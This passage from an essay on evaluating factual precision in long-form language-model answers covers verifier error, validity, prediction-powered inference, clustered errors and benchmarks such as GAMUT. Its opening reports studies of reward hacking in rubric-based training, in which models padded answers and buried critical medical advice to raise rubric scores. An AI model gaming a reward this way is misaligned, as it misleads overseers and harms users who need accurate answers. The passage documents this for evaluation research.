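| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

With coverage alone, the answers became almost four times as long, and precision fell by nearly half. A better verifier wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it can apply the rubric correctly and still miss faults that the rubric doesn't mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that even with a strong verifier, answers became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

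The extra material can also hide the most important point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model whose rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one of its answers, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. Cutting the answers by 42% did not restore the score, so length was not the whole problem. When the reward adds up points, several easy reminders can make up for missing the decision that matters most. Grouping related criteria, so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of those in a group, raised coverage to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, which was still well below the untrained model's score.

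How a reward combines coverage and precision affects the coverage a model reaches. Ryu and colleagues compared a simple average of the two with the harmonic mean, which F1@K also uses. Coverage reached 32.5% with the harmonic mean but only 26.2% with the simple average, because the simple average let the model make up for low coverage with high precision.

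## What justifies confidence that a score is correct

The "high confidence" in a score that Wanner and colleagues call for can mean at least four things:

- **A narrow sampling interval:** the score would change little if the researchers drew other prompts or claims of the same kind.
- **Repeatability:** the pipeline gives nearly the same score when it checks the same text again.
- **Agreement with human labels:** people who check the subclaims mostly reach the same verdicts.
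- **Validity:** the score measures what its users take it to measure.

A pipeline can have the first two and still be wrong. Suppose it checks 10,000 claims and accepts 5,400 of them, for a score of 54%. If the claims are independent, the usual formula gives a margin of plus or minus 1 point. A second run also gives 54%. But if the verifier is too strict, both scores are too low, and checking another 10,000 claims will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. In the extreme case, the trivial checker that accepts every claim gives 100% every time, with an interval of zero width.

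Agreement with human labels is better evidence, but people usually judge the pipeline's own subclaims against the evidence that the pipeline found, so they can't catch a claim that the decomposer dropped or a web page that the search missed. The labels are also uncertain. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of 300 claims, the two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of those they agreed on. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, these figures correspond to 0.50 and 0.65. VeriScore's figure is higher partly because it excludes the claims that the annotators disputed. Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all, which is an extraction error that checking them can't correct.

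*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* uses "confidence" in an unrelated sense. It gives each claim a confidence score based on how consistently a model repeats the claim across several answers. This helps find made-up claims, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as social status or teaching skill. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) draws on their work and compares reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias. It describes an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill rarely changes that much in a year, so the rating was unreliable. If the model had given 6 both times, it would have been reliable but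 could still have been wrong.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to generative AI and separates four levels of measurement. For factuality, the broad concept is everything people mean by accuracy, the precise definition is the share of claims that a chosen source supports, the instrument is the pipeline, and the measurement is the score. Separating these levels helps to sort out disagreements. People who count a date as one claim and people who count it as three disagree about the definition, whereas a decomposer that leaves out "food critic" fails to apply a definition that both sides accept.

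Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of validity, which apply to factual precision as follows:

| Kind of validity | Question about a factuality score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores and subclaims look plausible? | "Rights are civil" is a warning sign |
| Content | Does the list of claims cover what the text states, and nothing else? | VeriScore missed 44% of verifiable elements in one test |
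| Convergent | Does the score agree with validated measurements of the same thing? | Comparison with careful human scores |
| Discriminant | Does the score respond to anything other than factual precision? | An empty phrase raised several metrics' scores |
| Predictive | Does the score predict related outcomes that it doesn't include? | The number of corrections an editor has to make |
| Hypothesis | Does the score confirm what researchers already know? | Scores should fall as someone adds errors to a text |
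| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Models trained on it may learn to write filler |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and warn that agreement with unvalidated measures gives a false sense of security. For example, two pipelines that share a decomposer will omit the same claims, so their scores may agree closely even if both are wrong. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks for the same ability should agree with one another and be distinguishable from benchmarks for other abilities. If several factuality scores correlate as strongly with answer length as with one another, their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct.

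Wallach and colleagues argue that testing a pipeline on labelled data covers only one narrow kind of validity, and that researchers have to examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. For example, a verifier that works well on biographies may not work on medical advice.

Researchers often skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a chance-corrected scale). The review covers benchmarks of every kind, so the figures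 for factuality benchmarks could differ.

### Correcting a large automatic score with a small human sample

People can't label 10,000 claims cheaply, but they can label a few hundred and use the result to correct the automatic score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. For an average, it is

corrected score = automatic score − average error in the human-labelled sample

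The error for each claim is +1 if the verifier wrongly accepts it, −1 if the verifier wrongly rejects it, and 0 if the verifier is right. If people label 300 more claims and find 12 wrong acceptances and 36 wrong rejections, the average error is (12 − 36) ÷ 300, or −8 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the automatic score of 54% gives a corrected score of 62%.

The 95% interval has to allow for both samples:

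± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the automatic labels ÷ N)

Here n is 300 and N is 10,000, which gives 62% plus or minus 4.5 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human sample. The corrected interval is more than four times as wide as the original, but the original, 53% to 55%, does not contain the better estimate of 62%. Using the 300 human labels alone would give an interval of about plus or minus 5.5 points, so the automatic labels help a little. A better verifier, with 3 wrong acceptances and 12 wrong rejections, would shrink the interval to plus or minus 2.7 points.

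The method makes no assumption about how accurate the verifier is, but it assumes that the labelled claims are a random sample from the same population as the rest. An audit that balances accepted and rejected claims, as Amatya and colleagues' did, must first weight the claims to restore their real proportions. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already used this estimator for averages. The method needs human labels for each text generator, unlike the earlier correction based on a verifier's error rates.

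*PPI++* (2023) points out that automatic labels from a weak verifier can make the estimate less certain. The LLaMA-based checker from the 2023 study is a borderline case. It mislabelled about 24 of every 100 claims in ChatGPT's biographies, so the variance of its errors is about 0.24, the same as that of the human labels. Although the checker's score was within half a point of the human one, the original method would therefore give an interval no narrower than the human labels alone.

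*PPI++* solves this by giving the automatic labels a weight, λ. Setting λ to 0 leaves them out, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, according to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). For the LLaMA-based checker, the best weight would be about 0.5. A rough calculation that treats the claims as independent suggests that this weight would reduce the number of human labels needed for an interval of a given width by about a quarter.

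### Claims from one response are not independent

The intervals above are calculated as if each claim were a separate piece of evidence. But ChatGPT's score in the 2023 study was far lower for obscure people than for prominent ones, so claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. If a biography describes the wrong John Estes, most of its claims will be wrong for the same reason.

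Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this kind of dependence. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from sample to sample. For groups of equal size, Miller's formula reduces to

clustered error = ordinary error × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of claims per response and ρ is the correlation between claims from the same response. If m is 30 and ρ is 0.2, the error is 2.6 times as large. The 10,000 claims, from about 333 responses, then carry as much information as roughly 1,500 independent claims, and the original interval widens from 1 point either way to 2.6.

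Miller found effects of this size. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the ordinary standard error on DROP was 0.44 points, but the clustered standard error was 1.34. RACE-H, another reading test, has only a few questions per passage, and clustering raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

The same problem affects the choice of claims for human labelling. Three hundred claims from 300 different responses are close to independent. If they come from ten responses with 30 claims each, and the verifier's errors within a response have a correlation of 0.2, they give about as much information as 44 independent claims. Labelling whole responses is still useful for finding omissions, so a researcher may need both kinds of sample.

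FActScore averages over responses, so the simplest solution is to treat each response as one observation and calculate the interval from the variation between responses. Prediction-powered inference can do the same, using each response's automatic and human scores in place of the labels.

### How much omitted claims could matter

The corrected score of 62% applies only to the claims that the pipeline extracted. Let c be the share of all claims that it kept, P the precision among them, and q the precision among the omitted ones. The precision of the whole text is

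p = c × P + (1 − c) × q

Nobody has checked the omitted claims, so q could be anything from 0 to 1. The precision of the whole text therefore lies between

cP and cP + (1 − c)

If the pipeline kept 80% of the claims and 62% of those have support, then between 49.6% and 69.6% of all the claims have support. The width of this range always equals the share of claims the pipeline omitted, here 20 points. Checking more responses with the same pipeline would not narrow it.

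An audit of the omitted claims would. If people check some of them and find that 30% have support, the estimate becomes

0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.556

A rival pipeline's score of 55% may therefore be more accurate than the corrected 62%. Even the original 54% is closer to 55.6%. The verifier's strictness had lowered the score and the omissions had raised it, so correcting only for the strictness made the score less accurate.

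The audit can be small. With a random sample of 50 omitted claims, the 30% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but this contributes only 2.5 points of uncertainty to the final estimate because omitted claims are a fifth of the total. Combined with the uncertainty about P, the result is 55.6% plus or minus about 4.4 points.

The calculation assumes that the labels are correct, or that someone has corrected for their errors, as here. It also assumes that people agree on the full list of claims, since otherwise c has no definite value. Someone has to make that list by reading a sample of the original texts, preferably before seeing the pipeline's subclaims. They also have to remove any claims the pipeline invented first, because those belong to neither group.

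### The evidence that each comparison needs

A comparison between two scores can be sound even if both are wrong, but only if their errors are equal, because equal errors cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

**When one pipeline scores two text generators**, both should answer the same prompts, and the analysis should use the difference between their scores on each prompt. If each model's average score has a standard error of 2 points and the scores are treated as independent samples, the averages have to differ by about 5.5 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. If the two models' scores on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them prompt by prompt lowers this threshold to about 3.9 points. Biographies suit this method because most models do badly on the same obscure people. Collecting several answers per prompt also helps. According to *evalci*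 (2026), which presents software for these calculations, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Pairing accounts for chance but not for a verifier that treats the two models differently. Fiedler compared two models whose accuracy on mathematics questions was almost identical, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points. The verifier put Gemma 4.6 points behind, with an interval of 1.6 to 7.8. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 8.9 points. A check for differences in the verifier's quality was inconclusive, since its interval included zero. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. On biology questions, where the verifier was much worse at judging Gemma, even this method overestimated the difference,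 giving 14.9 points instead of 4.8. When the verifier is that poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable formula.

The models' omitted claims can also differ in accuracy. If the pipeline keeps 80% of each model's claims, a lead of less than 25 points could in theory disappear once someone checks the rest. That worst case is unlikely, but it justifies auditing a few omitted claims from each model.

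**One model before and after training.** Training can change the length, subject and wording of answers, which can change the errors the pipeline makes. Researchers therefore need the number of claims, the refusal rate and the share of relevant claims, and preferably results from a second pipeline not used in the training. They should also repeat the training. Amatya and colleagues trained only once with each method. Because they tested several methods on several measures, they applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance when there are many tests. Without a correction, about one in twenty tests of a useless method would look significant.

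Crediting a gain to a particular reward requires an even closer comparison, between the model just before and just after the reward is applied. Most of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested first train the model on example answers and then apply the reward, so comparing the final model only with the untrained one would have combined the effects of both steps. The researchers measured the second step separately and found that it changed precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points, with no significant differences.

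Comparing two pipelines on the same text means comparing their errors, so the errors can't cancel out. Neither a narrow interval nor a high correlation between the pipelines shows which is closer to the truth. To find out, someone has to choose one evidence source and one unit for counting claims, then list and label the claims in a sample of texts. The better pipeline for estimating factual precision is the one whose scores are closer to the scores from these labels over many texts, since a poor pipeline can be right by luck on a single text.

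**An absolute claim, such as "90% factual",** needs the most evidence. It has to specify the evidence source, the kind of prompts, the unit and how refusals are treated, and it needs corrections for wrong labels and omissions. Even Claimify included only 87.6% of the verifiable elements in its developers' test. If a pipeline kept that share of the claims and all the kept claims had support, that would guarantee support for only 87.6% of all the claims. If 95% of the kept claims had support, about 55% of the omitted ones would also need support for the total to reach 90%.

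### What developers report

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 identifies the prompts, the grading model and the possible labels, so readers know roughly what its error rates mean. The error rate was 1.0% with browsing and 3.7% without, which is fairly strong evidence that browsing helps, because the model, prompts and grader were the same. However, the grader also used the web, so answers based on web pages may have been easier for it to confirm.

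The 1.0% is harder to interpret as an absolute error rate. If the grader wrongly flagged one true claim in 200, about half of the reported errors would be false alarms. If it also missed some false claims, the true rate could be higher or lower than 1.0%. A random audit of 300 claims would include only about three flagged ones, so an auditor would have to sample flagged claims more heavily and then weight the results to correct for this.

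OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra counts flawed responses in conversations that users had flagged. This is a sensible way to compare models on difficult cases, but it does not estimate how often ordinary responses contain errors, because the flagged conversations had already gone wrong.

Meta's GAMUT, a public benchmark from August 2026, measures whether an answer includes the facts that a complete answer needs. It has 1,813 questions based on photographs, mostly from smart glasses, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Each question has a checklist with three levels of importance, weighted 60%, 30% and 10%. A language model marks each item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. As *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* explains, the score at each level is

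(M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of items met, partly met, missing and contradicted. An answer that meets six of ten items and misses four scores 60%. If it contradicts two of those four instead, it scores 17%. The best result, 58.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore doesn't mean that 58.7% of its claims were correct. An answer that met every item at the top level and missed everything else would score 60%.

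Meta's researchers give several kinds of evidence that GAMUT is valid. Human experts verified the checklists, which supports content validity. In a version without images, all the models' scores rose by a similar amount, which suggests that differences in recognising objects do not explain the ranking. The researchers also report that the results are robust to the choice of judge. This is evidence of reliability, but two judges can make the same mistakes. The ranking also matches what people already believed about the models' abilities, but we would expect that from a test of general ability as well as from a good factuality benchmark.

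The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that ranked first, to help write the questions and checklists. The human review makes bias towards Gemini less likely, but the checklists could still contain more of the facts that Gemini tends to mention. Repeating the scoring with checklists from another model would test this.

GAMUT also can't replace a measure of factual precision. The judge checks answers only against the checklist, so a false statement won't lower the score unless it contradicts an item. An answer could meet every item, add ten invented details and still get full marks.
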